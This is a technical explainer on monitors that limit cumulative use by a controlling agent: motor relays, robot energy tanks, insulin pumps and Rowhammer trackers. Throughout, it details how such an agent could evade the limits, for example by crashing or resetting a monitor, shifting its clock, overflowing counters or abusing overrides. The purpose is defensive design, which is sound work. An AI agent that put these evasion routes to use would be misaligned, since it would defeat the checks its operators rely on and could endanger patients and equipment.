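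Their score takes the larger of the new evidence and the faded old score at each iteration instead of adding the two, which matters to a designer who wants to use it for an actuator. Evidence of 0.4 in every iteration would keep the score at 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5, while a score that added them would reach 0.68 at the second iteration. Taking the larger value keeps a record of the worst recent event, which is reasonable for suspicion, but it can't detect many small charges that are harmful only together. The system counts certain actions with separate budgets.

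With a latch, an agent can't reopen the gate by waiting. In the design by Wu and colleagues, γ becomes 1 as soon as the software finds a definite breach of its admission, integrity or authorisation rules. The score then stays where it is, and the gate remains shut however long the agent waits. Their tests on AI agents confirmed that the latch makes this difference. A high score alone doesn't trigger the latch, because one mistaken judgement could then stop all later work.

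The latch can make the system unavailable for ordinary work. The system they tested had no procedure for clearing the latch, and when they tested its effect on ordinary work, the completion rate across all tasks was 0%. They recommend an authenticated clearance limited to a specific scope. For the pump, an operator could inspect the tank and then release only that pump.

### Counting start-up seconds

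Motor protection relays have used leaky buckets for years. The GE relay described earlier counts starts, while the REM610, from the Swiss-Swedish manufacturer ABB, times them. According to ABB's *Motor Protection Relay REM610 Technical Reference Manual*, the relay adds the seconds each start takes to a register, lowers the register at a set rate and blocks new starts while the register is above a set limit. A slow start, which heats the windings for longer, therefore adds more to the register.

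The user calculates both settings from the motor manufacturer's advice. If the manufacturer allows n starts of t seconds each within a period of $t_{\text{reset}}$ hours, then

$$\text{limit} = (n-1)\,t + \text{margin}, \qquad \text{countdown rate} = \frac{t}{t_{\text{reset}}}.$$

For three 60-second starts in four hours, the limit is 120 seconds plus the margin, and the register counts down at 60/4 = 15 seconds an hour.

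The formula has n − 1 because the relay checks only whether the register is already above the limit, not whether the next start would take it there. After two starts the register is at about 120 seconds, so the relay allows the third, which takes it to about 180. The margin allows for starts that run slightly long. ABB uses a limit of 121 seconds in one worked example and 130 in another. At 121, two 61-second starts in quick succession would block the third, whereas 130 tolerates starts of up to 65 seconds.

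The larger margin also shortens the wait. From 180 seconds, the register takes about 3 hours 56 minutes to fall to 121 but only 3 hours 20 minutes to fall to 130. With either setting, an agent that uses its three starts back to back can make a fourth within four hours, one more than the manufacturer allows. After that, the relay permits only one start every four hours, or six a day, while a sliding window of three starts in four hours would permit 18. To get all three starts back, the agent has to go 11 to 12 hours without starting the motor.

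Checking the old total without the new charge raises the bound from b + rT to b + $c_{\max}$ + rT, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible charge. This is tolerable for the motor because a separate function in the relay stops a start that goes on too long. It would be disastrous for a pump that accepted a single command for 1,000 litres while its total stood at 99.

The definition of a charge also needs care. The REM610 detects a start when the current jumps from below 12% to above 150% of its rated value in less than 60 milliseconds, so a motor whose current rises more gradually might add nothing to the register.

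The counter backs up the relay's main protection, which is an estimate of the motor's heat that rises and falls exponentially. A motor usually cools more slowly at standstill than when running, so the user sets a longer time constant for standstill, generally four to six times the heating time constant. This estimate does leave room for the heat of the next start. In the manual's example, one start uses 45% of the motor's thermal capacity, so the relay must refuse a start unless the estimate is below 55%, and ABB suggests setting this threshold at 50%. The estimate can still permit too many starts from cold, which is one reason to add the counter.

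The relay can also latch its output contacts. Anyone with access can clear the latch at the front panel, through a digital input or over the serial bus, so it restrains a controlling agent only if the agent can't write to the bus.

### Energy tanks in robots

Robot designers use a budget, called an energy tank, that refills through physical events rather than the passage of time. The tank is a running total, kept in software, of the energy the controller may still put into the robot. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, explain that the tank was originally meant to make robots passive, which roughly means that a robot can't generate an unlimited amount of energy by itself. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any passive object, even if the designers know nothing else about the object.

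The software multiplies force by velocity to get the power flowing from the controller into the robot. Energy leaves the tank when the controller speeds the arm up and flows back in when the arm pushes against the controller, as it does while braking. Some versions also add the energy that the robot loses to damping to the tank. If the tank is nearly empty, the software disconnects the controller until energy flows in again or a supervising program adds some.

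The energy tank is a token bucket that refills when the robot absorbs energy. A motionless robot exchanges no energy, so an agent can't refill the tank by waiting. It has to make the robot absorb energy, for example by lowering a load. Over any interval, the controller can deliver no more than the energy stored at the start plus the energy the tank receives during that interval.

That bound limits how much energy is released but not how fast. As long as the tank isn't empty, it passes every command unchanged, and a full tank can discharge in a fraction of a second. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) calculate a speed limit of 0.15 metres a second for a Franka Emika Panda arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg, if it might strike the face of someone who is free to recoil. At that speed the arm carries about 0.06 joules. A tank holding 10 joules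 could accelerate the same mass to 1.9 metres a second. The robot would still be passive, and both papers warn against treating passivity as proof of safety.

A cap on stored energy deals with part of the problem. Califano and colleagues describe a virtual overflow valve that discards incoming energy once the tank reaches a set level, so a robot can't save up a large reserve during hours of gentle work. A cap on power limits how fast energy leaves the tank. At 1 watt, releasing 10 joules takes at least ten seconds, which gives a person time to move away. Neither cap replaces the other, because 1 watt for ten seconds can still accelerate a freely moving arm to 1.9 metres a second.

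Combining them isn't always straightforward. Zanella and colleagues discuss one recent tank design that can strictly enforce an upper bound on energy or on power, but not on both at once. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning* takes a more direct route for a robot that follows a trained policy. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies each command by a factor between 0 and 1 that is no larger than

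$$\min\left(\frac{P_{\max}}{p},\; \frac{E}{p\,\Delta t}\right),$$

where p is the power that the command calls for, $P_{\max}$ is the power cap, E is the energy left and Δt is the length of the control step. Suppose a command calls for 20 watts during one millisecond under a 5-watt cap. With 0.01 joules left the power cap decides, and the command shrinks to a quarter. With 0.002 joules left the energy decides, and it shrinks to a tenth. The update rule in this design only ever subtracts energy, so the tank works as a one-off budget and no sequence of movements can refill it.

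A small tank also reacts faster. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) divides the tank into two chambers, one for the force the task needs and one for energy from unexpected interaction. It suggests capping the second chamber at, for example, 0.1 joules, which a net outflow of 10 watts would empty in a hundredth of a second. The controller gradually withdraws its force as either chamber runs low.

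A small tank has the drawback of running out during legitimate work. Cao, Tang and Li (2026), in *Offset-Free Patient-Torque Estimation for a Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeleton*, measured this effect in a simulation of a motorised knee brace that guides a patient's leg through an exercise. Their tank covers the corrective torque, the part of the motor's effort that counters disturbances such as a muscle spasm. Corrective torque drains the tank when it drives the joint's motion. When it resists the motion, 80% of the energy absorbed returns to the tank, up to a maximum level. Returning less than the full amount prevents an agent from gaining energy by moving the joint back and forth, and leaves some room for measurement error. If a command needs more energy than the tank holds, the software scales the torque down to use exactly what is left.

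In a test meant to force the limit to act, the tank started with only 0.05 joules. The software reduced the torque 2,441 times over eight seconds, and the stored energy ended at zero without ever going below it. The knee's root-mean-square tracking error was 368.7 milliradians, or about 21 degrees, whereas controllers with the same disturbance estimator stayed below 6 milliradians in the paper's main benchmark. The limit worked as designed, but the brace could no longer hold the leg to its path. Anyone who can drain such a tank can therefore disable the assistance, which may itself be a hazard.

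Cao and colleagues note that the tank also leaves out both the torque that compensates for the leg's known dynamics and the inner loop that drives the motor. It calculates power from the commanded torque, but in a more detailed model of the motor and its spring, 73 newton-metres reached the joint when the command was limited to 60. A tank that relies on the commanded torque can therefore undercount the energy that the patient's leg receives.

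## What happens when the counter is reset or its clock is wrong?

The bounds worked out so far hold only if the monitor's total falls as its rule prescribes. Several ordinary events can clear the total all at once:

- a loss of power, if the monitor keeps the total only in working memory;
- an operator's override, such as an emergency restart of a motor;
- recovery from a fault, if the software restarts with an empty record;
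- a change of mode, if each mode keeps its own total;
- a new session, if the total belongs to the session, which is a risk with AI agents that begin each task afresh;
- an overflow, in which a counter passes its largest value and returns to zero.

Under the threat model, the agent can't rewrite the monitor's total. But an agent that can trigger one of these events doesn't need to, because the event resets the total to zero, which is the value it would have chosen.

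### How much each reset adds

In the leaky bucket's bookkeeping, a reset is one more way for litres to leave the record, and each reset can remove at most b, the bucket's capacity. With N resets in an interval of length T, the most that can pass is therefore

$$b + rT + Nb.$$

Under the window rules, too, each reset adds at most one more allowance of L.

If the agent can trigger resets at will, N has no upper limit, so the rule sets no finite bound. Suppose the pump's monitor takes 30 seconds to restart and comes back with an empty record. The agent pumps 100 litres in two minutes, triggers a restart and begins again. It can do this 24 times an hour, which puts 2,400 litres into the tank. Lengthening the window from an hour to a week doesn't change that figure, because each restart erases the record before any of it expires. Only the pump's flow rate of 3,000 litres an hour still limits the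 agent.

An agent without access to a power switch could reset the counter just as well by sending a malformed command that crashes the monitor. The counter can also reset by accident, for example if the pump and its monitor share a weak power supply and each start of the pump lowers the voltage enough to restart the monitor.

### Insulin pumps that lose their history

Insulin pumps are the clearest documented case. Many subtract their estimate of the insulin still active in the body when they suggest a new dose. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Pump Reset Alarm* (2023), a reset of the company's t:slim X2 pump stops all insulin delivery and sets this estimate to zero, even if insulin is still active. The reset keeps the user's settings but erases the record of recent doses. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Pump & IOB Reset Alarm on the Tandem Mobi System* (2024) describes the same behavior in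 a newer pump.

Tandem Diabetes Care tells users not to rely on the pump's estimate of active insulin immediately after a reset, and to ask a healthcare professional how long to wait. It also tells them not to depend on the Max Hourly Bolus Alert for the first 60 minutes (a bolus is a dose given on top of the steady background supply). An hour is long enough for an hourly total, because doses from before the reset would no longer count toward it, but active insulin can take longer to clear.

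A worked example shows the size of the possible error. Insulet's *Omnipod DASH User Guide* (2021) gives a simple formula for a different pump, in which the active insulin falls in a straight line to zero over a period set for the user:

$$\text{active insulin} = \frac{\text{duration} - \text{time since dose}}{\text{duration}} \times \text{dose}.$$

With a duration of four hours, an 8-unit dose at 6 pm leaves 6 units active at 7 pm. Suppose the user's blood glucose is then 200 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 100, and each unit lowers it by 50. The preliminary correction is 2 units, but the 6 active units exceed this, so the calculator suggests no correction. If the calculator had lost its record at 7 pm and restarted from zero, it would have suggested the full 2 units, enough to lower blood glucose by a further 100.

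Insulet handles missing history differently. If the controller's internal clock resets, the calculator stays disabled for 8.5 hours and the screen doesn't show an estimate of active insulin. Another manufacturer, MiniMed, similarly makes its Flex pump's automated mode unavailable for five hours if a power loss or software error clears the active insulin value. If someone clears it by hand, the automated mode needs a new 48-hour warm-up.

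During the Omnipod DASH's lockout, users can still calculate a dose manually and deliver it, up to a maximum for each dose. That is sensible for a person who may urgently need insulin, but it would be a poor rule for an automated agent, which could escape the cumulative check by causing a clock reset and would then face only a cap on each command. MiniMed's rule is a better model for an agent because it stops the automated controller from dosing until the record is usable again but still lets the person dose.

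The manufacturers also differ over doses of unknown size. If a t:slim X2 detects a second blockage soon after a first, it may be unable to determine how much of a dose it delivered. According to Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump User Guide*, the pump then displays a message that it did not add the dose to the active insulin. In the comparable case of a user discarding an Omnipod pod with a dose still unconfirmed, Insulet disables the calculator for the full duration of insulin action. Insulet's approach is safer for a cumulative limit. If the water pump's monitor loses contact halfway through a 50-litre run, it should count all 50 litres, because counting nothing could let the agent repeat the run at once, while counting too much causes an unnecessary wait at worst.

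A total can also fail without a reset. In April 2020 Insulet began recalling 400 Omnipod DASH systems in Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod DASH Insulin Management System* (2020), data processing could slow down after about two months of use. The calculator could then fail to subtract the correct amount of active insulin before suggesting a dose. The FDA attributed the problem to the device's design. It arose only when users opened the calculator through the menu, so Insulet told them to use the home screen button until it had replaced the software. A monitor at the pump should likewise send every command through the same check, and refuse the command if it can't read an up-to-date total in time.

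The recall and the manuals describe faults and precautions, but they don't describe any case of a person or program exploiting a reset to get more insulin.

### How motor relays restart

A relay that loses its record of a motor's recent starts may allow another one while the windings are still hot. GE's *Maximum Starting Rate*, a part of the 869 relay's manual, says the relay stores its start history in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. When power returns, the relay checks whether its clock kept working. If so, it carries on counting as before. If the clock failed or went back to its factory setting, the relay resumes the countdown from the lockout time that remained when the power failed. For example, if the power fails with 20 minutes of lockout left and returns ten minutes later with the clock wrong, the motor waits another 20 minutes, ten more than necessary.

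When ABB's REM610 relay powers up, it sets its heat estimate to about 70% of the motor's thermal capacity, so that it will still trip in time if the motor is hot. The estimate then moves gradually towards the motor's actual condition. This is far safer than starting at zero, but the motor can be hotter than 70%. Suppose a motor is at 95% and may not restart until the estimate falls below 50%, and the estimate decays exponentially with a time constant of 60 minutes. The normal wait is about 39 minutes. If someone turns the relay off and on again straight away, the estimate drops to 70% and the wait shrinks to about 20 minutes. An agent that cycled the power after every start could therefore start the motor almost twice as often, if no other limit prevented it.

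Restarting at the maximum removes that advantage. If the pump's leaky bucket restarts at 100 litres after every reset, its recorded total is never below the true total, so the bound is again b + rT, however many resets occur. The drawback is that a full burst isn't available until an hour after each restart. If the power fails every half hour, the agent never gets a burst of more than about 50 litres.

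Saving the total avoids most of that delay, provided the monitor saves it at the right time. If the monitor saves only once a minute, a power cut just before a save can erase nearly 50 litres from the record. The monitor should instead add the volume to be pumped to the saved total before it lets the pump start. To reduce wear on the memory, it can reserve 10 litres at a time, so a burst of 100 litres needs only ten writes. After a power cut, it would count the whole reservation as used.

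A counter's memory may depend on a battery. ABB states that the REM610 retains its events and number of starts through a power loss only if the battery is in place and charged, and recommends replacing the battery every five years. ABB doesn't list the register of start-up seconds described earlier among the retained data, so anyone who relies on that register should test it by cutting the power and checking its value afterward.

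A latch also has to survive a restart, or switching the power off and on will clear it. In Schneider Electric's TeSys island, a system that controls groups of motors, a protection function that has stopped a motor stays tripped through a power cycle. Schneider Electric's *Trip Reset* lists two exceptions, the functions for reversed current phases and for phase configuration. Faulty wiring will still be there after the restart, so losing the record of it is probably less serious than losing a record of heat.

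### Clocks that jump

A monitor uses elapsed time to calculate how much past use still counts toward the limit, so an agent that can set the clock can control that amount. Moving the clock forward by an hour empties the pump's leaky bucket, expires every entry in its sliding window and opens a new fixed window. This has the same effect as a reset, although the stored total may look normal.

The effect of a backward jump is harder to predict because it depends on how the programmer wrote the subtraction. Suppose the bucket contains 100 litres and the clock goes back an hour. The formula given earlier would raise the total to 200 litres and block the pump for at least an hour. But if the program stores elapsed time as a 32-bit number that can't be negative, minus one second becomes 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years, and the bucket empties at once. A third program might treat negative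 elapsed time as zero but save the new, earlier clock reading. When someone later corrects the clock, the program calculates that an hour has passed and immediately drains 100 litres. An agent could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

Fixed windows have a similar fault. If the monitor clears its total whenever the hour changes, an agent can move the clock back and forth across 11:00 and get a new allowance each time.

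An outside signal often sets the clock, so it deserves as much suspicion as a command. ABB's REM610 relay can take its time from messages on the serial bus or from regular pulses on a digital input. According to ABB, a message writes the time directly to the clock. The relay rejects a once-a-second pulse that differs from its own clock by more than 0.05 seconds, and adjusts the clock by only 5 milliseconds for each pulse it accepts. If the relay receives both messages and pulses and they don't agree closely enough, the clock can suddenly jump forward or back by a second or a minute.

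In a pump monitor with a similar clock, the pulse rule would let false pulses advance the clock by at most 5 milliseconds per second, or 18 seconds in an hour. That would let the agent pump about half a litre extra, whereas a single false message could let it pump the full 100 litres extra.

Insulet requires users to suspend insulin delivery before they change the controller's time or date, and the pod on the body has its own clock for the background dose. The controller also ignores readings from a paired blood glucose meter if the meter's clock differs from its own by more than five minutes. Comparing two clocks this way detects a jump in one of them, as long as the same signal doesn't set both.

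The simplest protection for a cumulative limit is to measure elapsed time with a monotonic counter instead of the time of day. Such a counter only increases, for example by one each millisecond, and nobody can set it. The monitor subtracts the previous reading from the current one to get the elapsed time. These counters usually restart from zero at power-up and can't measure how long the power was off, so the safe approach is to restore the saved total and count the outage as zero elapsed time. If an agent might restore an old copy of the saved total, the monitor also needs a second monotonic counter, kept in non-volatile memory. The monitor stores that counter's value with each save and rejects any copy with an earlier value.

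### Counters that run out of room

A 16-bit counter that counts litres can hold at most 65,535. At the next litre, some counters wrap to zero and others saturate, meaning they stay at the maximum.

Wrapping can defeat a limit in a single command. Suppose the pump's total is 99 litres and the agent asks for 65,437 litres. The sum, 65,536, wraps to zero. Since zero is below the limit of 100, the monitor allows the command and stores zero as the new total. The program can prevent this by checking whether the charge is larger than the remaining room, L − X. That subtraction can't overflow while the total X is between zero and the limit L. A cap on the size of each command would also have stopped this command.

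Saturation is safe if the stored number is the total being limited, because a total stuck at its maximum keeps the pump blocked. It is dangerous if the number is a lifetime meter and the monitor calculates the past hour's use by subtracting the reading of an hour ago from the current one. Within an hour of the meter sticking at 65,535, that difference falls to zero and stays there, however much water flows. A wrapping meter would be better here, because subtraction that wraps in the same way gives the right answer across the overflow, provided the meter advances by less than one full cycle between the readings. A monitor with a saturating meter should treat the maximum as a fault and block the pump until someone replaces or resets the meter.

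Timers also overflow. A 32-bit count of milliseconds wraps after about 49.7 days. With wrapping subtraction, an idle period longer than that looks shorter than it was, which only delays the agent. A program that directly compares readings from before and after the wrap may treat the later one as earlier.

### What an emergency override erases

Manufacturers provide overrides because operators sometimes need a motor to run even at the risk of damaging it, as when a drainage pump has to run during a flood. The MotorSeT in the table is a Schneider Electric soft starter, which brings a motor up to speed gradually. Schneider Electric's *Motor Overload Protection* (2025) covers the MotorSeT's override, and GE's *869 Motor Protection System* describes how the 869 relay's override affects the heat estimate.

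| Device | What the override erases | How someone triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| GE 869 | The whole heat estimate, all trips and alarms, and the oldest recorded start | Any contact input or internal logic signal that an engineer assigns |
| ABB REM610 | Enough of the heat estimate and start-up register to allow at least one start | A chosen digital input, at most once every ten minutes |
| Schneider MotorSeT | The whole heat estimate, but not the overload trip | The Tools menu, behind a PIN if the owner has set one |

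On the 869, each new override signal during a lockout erases one more start, so an agent that could send a signal before every start would never reach the hourly limit. The relay raises an alarm if the signal lasts ten seconds, which would catch a stuck switch but not a series of short pulses. GE says that a hot temperature sensor can still trip the motor and that the required delay after a stop remains in force. In the company's 2014 paper on the relay, however, the override cancels all four checks on starting, including that delay. An engineer who depends on the delay should test whether the override cancels it.

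ABB's override erases less of the history. It lowers both totals to just below their blocking levels, so most of the history remains. The relay also records an event code that nobody can filter out of its reports. But one override every ten minutes could still permit about 24 starts in four hours for a motor whose manufacturer allows three. While the override is active, temperature sensors, if the relay has them, would trip only at a threshold 10% higher than usual.

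Schneider's override lets a hot motor start as if it were completely cold. With the default settings, a motor at 100% must cool for about 11 minutes before it can restart, and the override removes that wait. Schneider Electric warns that using the override compromises protection and may shorten the motor's life, and limits it to emergencies. The PIN offers only modest protection because, according to Schneider Electric's *Parameter Descriptions* (2025), the factory reset is always accessible so that an owner who has lost the PIN can regain access.

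Wiring and configuration determine whether a controlling agent can trigger any of this. Siemens' *SIMOCODE pro* describes a motor management system whose emergency start deletes the thermal memory each time, and an engineer can connect the trigger for that start to any signal. The REM610 accepts a new heat estimate over the serial bus, though it records an event when that happens. Schneider Electric's *Reset Modes* explains that the TeSys Tera can let a controller reset trips over the network, but the engineer chooses the permitted methods separately for each protection function. If an agent sends its commands through that controller, the engineer can restrict the important resets to a physical button. The reset inputs on Schneider Electric's MotorSeT clear trips but not lockouts, so a remote party can acknowledge a fault without skipping the wait.

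Automatic recovery needs a limit too, since an agent may be able to cause the fault that triggers it. On the TeSys island, the engineer can set a maximum number of automatic reset attempts or let them continue indefinitely, according to Schneider Electric's *Auto-Reset*. The MiniMed 780G insulin pump has the strictest cap among these devices. Its user may need to clear active insulin after practising with the buttons, because the pump has recorded doses that nobody received. MiniMed's *Clearing active insulin* explains that the option works only once and then disappears from the menu.

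The water pump needs a strict cap on overrides. By the formula for resets, one full override a day raises the 100-litre bucket's daily maximum from 2,500 litres to 2,600. At ABB's rate of one every ten minutes, 144 overrides a day would raise it to 16,900 litres. The monitor also has to keep its count of overrides through a power loss, or the agent can regain used overrides by restarting it.

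## How have memory chips protected small counters from attackers who know the rules?

The physics of memory chips imposes a cumulative limit, and attackers have spent more than a decade looking for ways past it. Designers of defences have little room for counters, and they assume an attacker who knows every rule and can time each access precisely, much like the agent in the pump's threat model.

### Too many openings before a refresh

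A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form rows, and the memory must open a whole row before a program can read or change anything in it. Because the charge leaks, the memory refreshes every row, restoring its charge, every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Opening a row again and again makes charge leak faster from the rows beside it. If one of those rows loses too much charge before its next refresh, some of its bits flip, a fault called Rowhammer (*Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, 2026).

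An ordinary program can flip bits in memory by repeatedly accessing its own data, and those bits may belong to another program or to the operating system. Qureshi and Qazi (2024) warn in *MOAT* that an attacker can gain higher privileges by flipping bits in the tables that control access to memory.

Each opening of a row counts as one towards the limit, which is the number of openings that the neighbouring rows can withstand between their refreshes. The limit fell from about 139,000 openings in 2014 to 4,800 in 2020. Saxena and Qureshi (2023), in *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold*, thought it might drop below 100 by the end of the decade. According to Taneja and Qureshi (2026), in *From Fleet to Lab*, it has instead stayed between 5,000 and 12,000 in DDR5, the current generation of memory. These limits are still easy to reach, because a program can open a row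 about every 46 nanoseconds, so 4,800 openings take less than a quarter of a millisecond.

A 64-gigabyte memory has about 8 million rows, so keeping even a one-byte counter for each would fill 8 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. The trackers that manufacturers built into the previous generation of memory chips could follow only 1 to 30 rows at a time. Attackers defeated them by opening more rows than the trackers could hold, which pushed the dangerous rows out of the record.

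### Acting at half the threshold

Most defences respond to a high count by refreshing the neighbouring rows early. Suppose a defence does this when a row's count reaches T, and clears all its counts every 64 milliseconds. The memory refreshes different rows at different times, so the clearing usually falls between two refreshes of any given neighbour. An attacker can open a row T − 1 times before the clearing and T − 1 times after it without the count ever reaching T. The neighbours then go through almost 2T openings without a refresh, which matches the fixed window's bound of 2L.

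Clearing each row's counter when that row is refreshed doesn't solve the problem, because the counter measures the danger to neighbouring rows, and refreshing the row doesn't protect them. Qureshi and Qazi point out that a row can be opened T times shortly before its refresh and T times shortly after, while the counter shows only T.

START, the design by Saxena and Qureshi, acts at half the threshold. For memory that can withstand 256 openings, it refreshes the neighbours at a count of 128. An attacker can then fit in 127 openings before the counter is cleared and 127 after, and the next opening triggers the refresh. Earlier trackers commonly halve the threshold too.

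Halving the limit halved the pump's sustained flow, but a memory that acts early only has to refresh a few more rows. START also saves space by creating counters only for rows that programs have opened in the current 64 milliseconds, on average about 4% of the total. It keeps them in part of the processor's cache, which normally holds recently used data. In simulations with a threshold of 256, the counters took up 9.4% of the cache and START slowed programs by about 1%, compared with 0.2% for an ideal tracker that used no cache.

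### Two tables that take turns

*BlockHammer* (Yağlıkçı, Patel and colleagues, 2021) keeps the recent history, instead of compensating for its loss, by using two tables of counters and clearing them at different times.

Each table is a counting Bloom filter, in which many rows share a small number of counters. In the main configuration, 1,024 counters serve a bank of 65,536 rows. (A bank is a section of memory in which only one row can be open at a time.) Four formulas each map a row to a counter, and every opening of the row adds one to those counters. To look up a row, the hardware reads its counters and takes the smallest value. Openings of other rows may have raised that value, but nothing lowers it between clearings, so it is never below the row's true count since the last clearing. Sharing counters therefore can't hide an attack, though it can slow down a harmless program by inflating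 the counts for its rows.

Both tables record every opening, but the hardware checks only the active one to see whether a row has reached the limit. Every 32 milliseconds, the hardware clears the active table and makes the other one active. The newly active table has already recorded the previous 32 milliseconds, so a burst just before the switch still counts just after it. The active table always holds between 32 and 64 milliseconds of history.

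BlockHammer slows a busy row down instead of refreshing its neighbours. Once the count reaches $N_{\text{slow}}$, the hardware enforces a minimum gap between openings of

$$t_{\text{gap}} = \frac{t_{\text{life}} - N_{\text{slow}}\, t_{\text{open}}}{N_{\max} - N_{\text{slow}}},$$

where $t_{\text{life}}$ is the time between two clearings of the same table (64 milliseconds), $t_{\text{open}}$ is the shortest possible time between openings (46.25 nanoseconds) and $N_{\max}$ is the number of openings allowed in 64 milliseconds. The paper sets $N_{\max}$ to 16,384, half of what the memory can withstand, because an attacker can work on both sides of a row at once. Slowing begins at 8,192. The fastest burst of that size takes about 0.4 milliseconds, and the formula spreads the other 8,192 openings over the remaining 63.6, one every 7.8 microseconds or so. Ordinary programs in the simulations opened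 a row at most 314 times in 64 milliseconds, so they seldom met the limit.

To prove that the limit holds, Yağlıkçı and colleagues divided time into 32-millisecond epochs, each lasting from one switch to the next. They sorted the epochs into five types according to how often an attacker opens a row in the current epoch and the one before. They then calculated the most openings that each type permits and worked out which types can follow which. Using a solver, they found that no sequence of epochs can break the limit within one refresh period in their configuration, even if the attacker knows the whole design. Unlike a test that replays past traffic, such a proof also covers patterns that nobody has thought of.

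The proof, as the paper summarises it, assumes that each refresh period contains whole epochs, but a neighbour's refresh can come partway through an epoch. The stated rules appear to let an attacker open a row 8,192 times just before one epoch ends, about 4,100 times at the slow rate in the next, and about 8,100 times in the third, when the active table no longer includes the first burst. The 64 milliseconds starting with the first burst would then contain about 20,400 openings, which is a quarter more than 16,384 but far less than double. A designer who borrows the method could compensate by cutting $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\text{slow}}$ by a fifth.

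The tables also grow as memory becomes more fragile. For 16 banks, the whole design needs about 53 kilobytes if the memory can withstand 32,000 openings and nearly 500 kilobytes if it can withstand only 1,000.

### Clearing counters in step with the refresh

JEDEC, which sets memory standards, has since extended the DDR5 standard with an optional counter for every row. Each counter is stored in the row itself, so it doesn't use up scarce fast memory. The standard leaves manufacturers to decide how to choose the rows that need attention. MOAT is one design for making that choice, and it also includes a safe way to clear the counters.

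MOAT refreshes rows in physical order, eight at a time, and assumes that opening a row can disturb the two nearest rows on each side. Suppose it has just refreshed rows 1 to 8 and is about to clear their counters. Row 4's old count no longer matters, because row 4 can disturb only rows 2, 3, 5 and 6, which MOAT has already refreshed. But row 7 can also disturb row 9, and row 8 can disturb rows 9 and 10, which MOAT has not yet refreshed. MOAT therefore copies the counters of rows 7 and 8 into fast memory before it clears the originals, and it adds any new openings to the copies. After it refreshes rows 9 to 16, it replaces those copies with the counters of rows 15 and 16.

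The two copies take 2 bytes in each bank, and the whole design needs 7 bytes of fast memory per bank in addition to the counters in the rows. It needs so little because, with the order in which the memory refreshes rows, only two rows at a time have old counts that must be kept. If the memory refreshed rows in a scattered order, many more cleared counters would need copies.

### What gets through between alarm and response

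MOAT raises an alarm when a row's count passes 64. The memory controller, which sends commands to the memory, must then pause so that the chip can refresh the row's neighbours. Qureshi and Qazi calculated that the memory must withstand 99 openings for MOAT to protect it, because the pause does not begin at once and there must be a gap between alarms. Without the delay and the gap, it would have to withstand only about 66.

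The difference comes from row openings that the standard allows around each alarm. The controller may carry on with ordinary commands for up to 180 nanoseconds after an alarm, as *Loaded Dice* (2026) also describes, which is long enough for three openings. At least one more must follow the pause before the next alarm. Four extra openings matter little when only one row is near the limit, but an attacker can bring many rows to a count of 64 and then set off their alarms one after another. Each alarm deals with one row in the bank, and the attacker spends the extra openings on the rows still waiting. The last row reaches the highest total, up to 99. With an internal threshold of 128, the highest total is 161, so the excess is about the same.

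An actuator can exceed its limit in a similar way if its monitor reacts only after the total reaches the limit, because commands already under way continue for a while. If the pump's valve takes three seconds to close, a pump running at 50 litres a minute delivers another 2.5 litres. The excess is larger here too when pumps must wait their turn to be stopped. If ten pumps reach their limits together and a shared controller can stop one every six seconds, the tenth runs for another minute and delivers 50 litres too many. A designer can lower the internal limit by the largest possible excess, as MOAT does, or have the monitor add each command's full amount to the total before the command starts.

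In simulations of 21 workloads, MOAT with an internal threshold of 64 slowed programs by 0.28% on average compared with a system that raises no alarms. That figure includes the slowdown from pauses but not from counting. Updating a counter every time a row closes makes the memory slower, and Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown from per-row counting at about 8.4%, even when nobody is attacking.

### A queue without counts

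Panopticon, an earlier design from Microsoft, inspired the standard's per-row counters. Each time a row's count rose by 128, Panopticon put the row's address in a queue with room for eight and refreshed the neighbours of the queued rows in order of arrival. Because the queue held addresses but no counts, a row at the back could be opened many more times while it waited without moving forward.

Qureshi and Qazi showed that an attacker could fill the queue and keep opening the last row, slowly enough that new entries arrived no faster than old ones left. The queue never overflowed, so it never triggered an alarm. The row received 128 openings before it joined the queue and 8 × 128 = 1,024 while it waited, for a total of 1,152, nine times the intended threshold. Starting the counters at random values didn't solve the problem, because an attack that relied on chance still reached about 1,145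 openings within five minutes.

MOAT stores one row and its count for each bank instead of keeping such a queue. It replaces the stored row when a busier one appears, and raises an alarm if any row passes the internal threshold, whether or not that row is stored. *Loaded Dice* still lists MOAT among the secure designs. A pump monitor would repeat Panopticon's mistake if it put a suspicious pump on an operator's inspection list and then let the pump run without a limit until the operator arrived.

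### Two modes, two allowances

Microsoft now uses a different defence, Sigries, in its Azure Cobalt 200 server processors. Sigries divides each bank into parts and normally gives each part a few dozen counters. If an attacker opens too many rows in one part for its counters to follow, Sigries switches that part to random sampling for several minutes. In this mode, each time a row is opened, there is a small chance that Sigries refreshes the neighbouring rows.

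Taneja and Qureshi argue that switching between Sigries's counting and sampling modes is unsafe, even though each mode is safe alone. In their example, the threshold is 3,000 openings and the sampling rate is one in 150, so sampling has about a one in 500 million chance of missing a row 3,000 times in succession. But when Sigries switches back to counting, its counters start from zero and allow the row another 1,500 openings. The attacker therefore needs sampling to miss the row only 1,500 times, which has a chance of about one in 22,000. If sampling has already missed 2,500 openings, the total can reach 4,000.

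Microsoft knew that the opposite switch, from counting to sampling, has a weakness, because a row may already have used much of its allowance when Sigries makes the change. Sigries limits this exposure to less than an hour a year for each part of the memory, but an attacker can move from one part to the next. Taneja and Qureshi count 6,144 parts in a Cobalt 200 system and calculate that one of them would be exposed 70% of the time, and that a bit would flip after about one second on average. They had to estimate Sigries's settings, which Microsoft has not disclosed, and they calculated the result rather than attacking a real server. Their criticism of the separate allowances depends less on the exact numbers.

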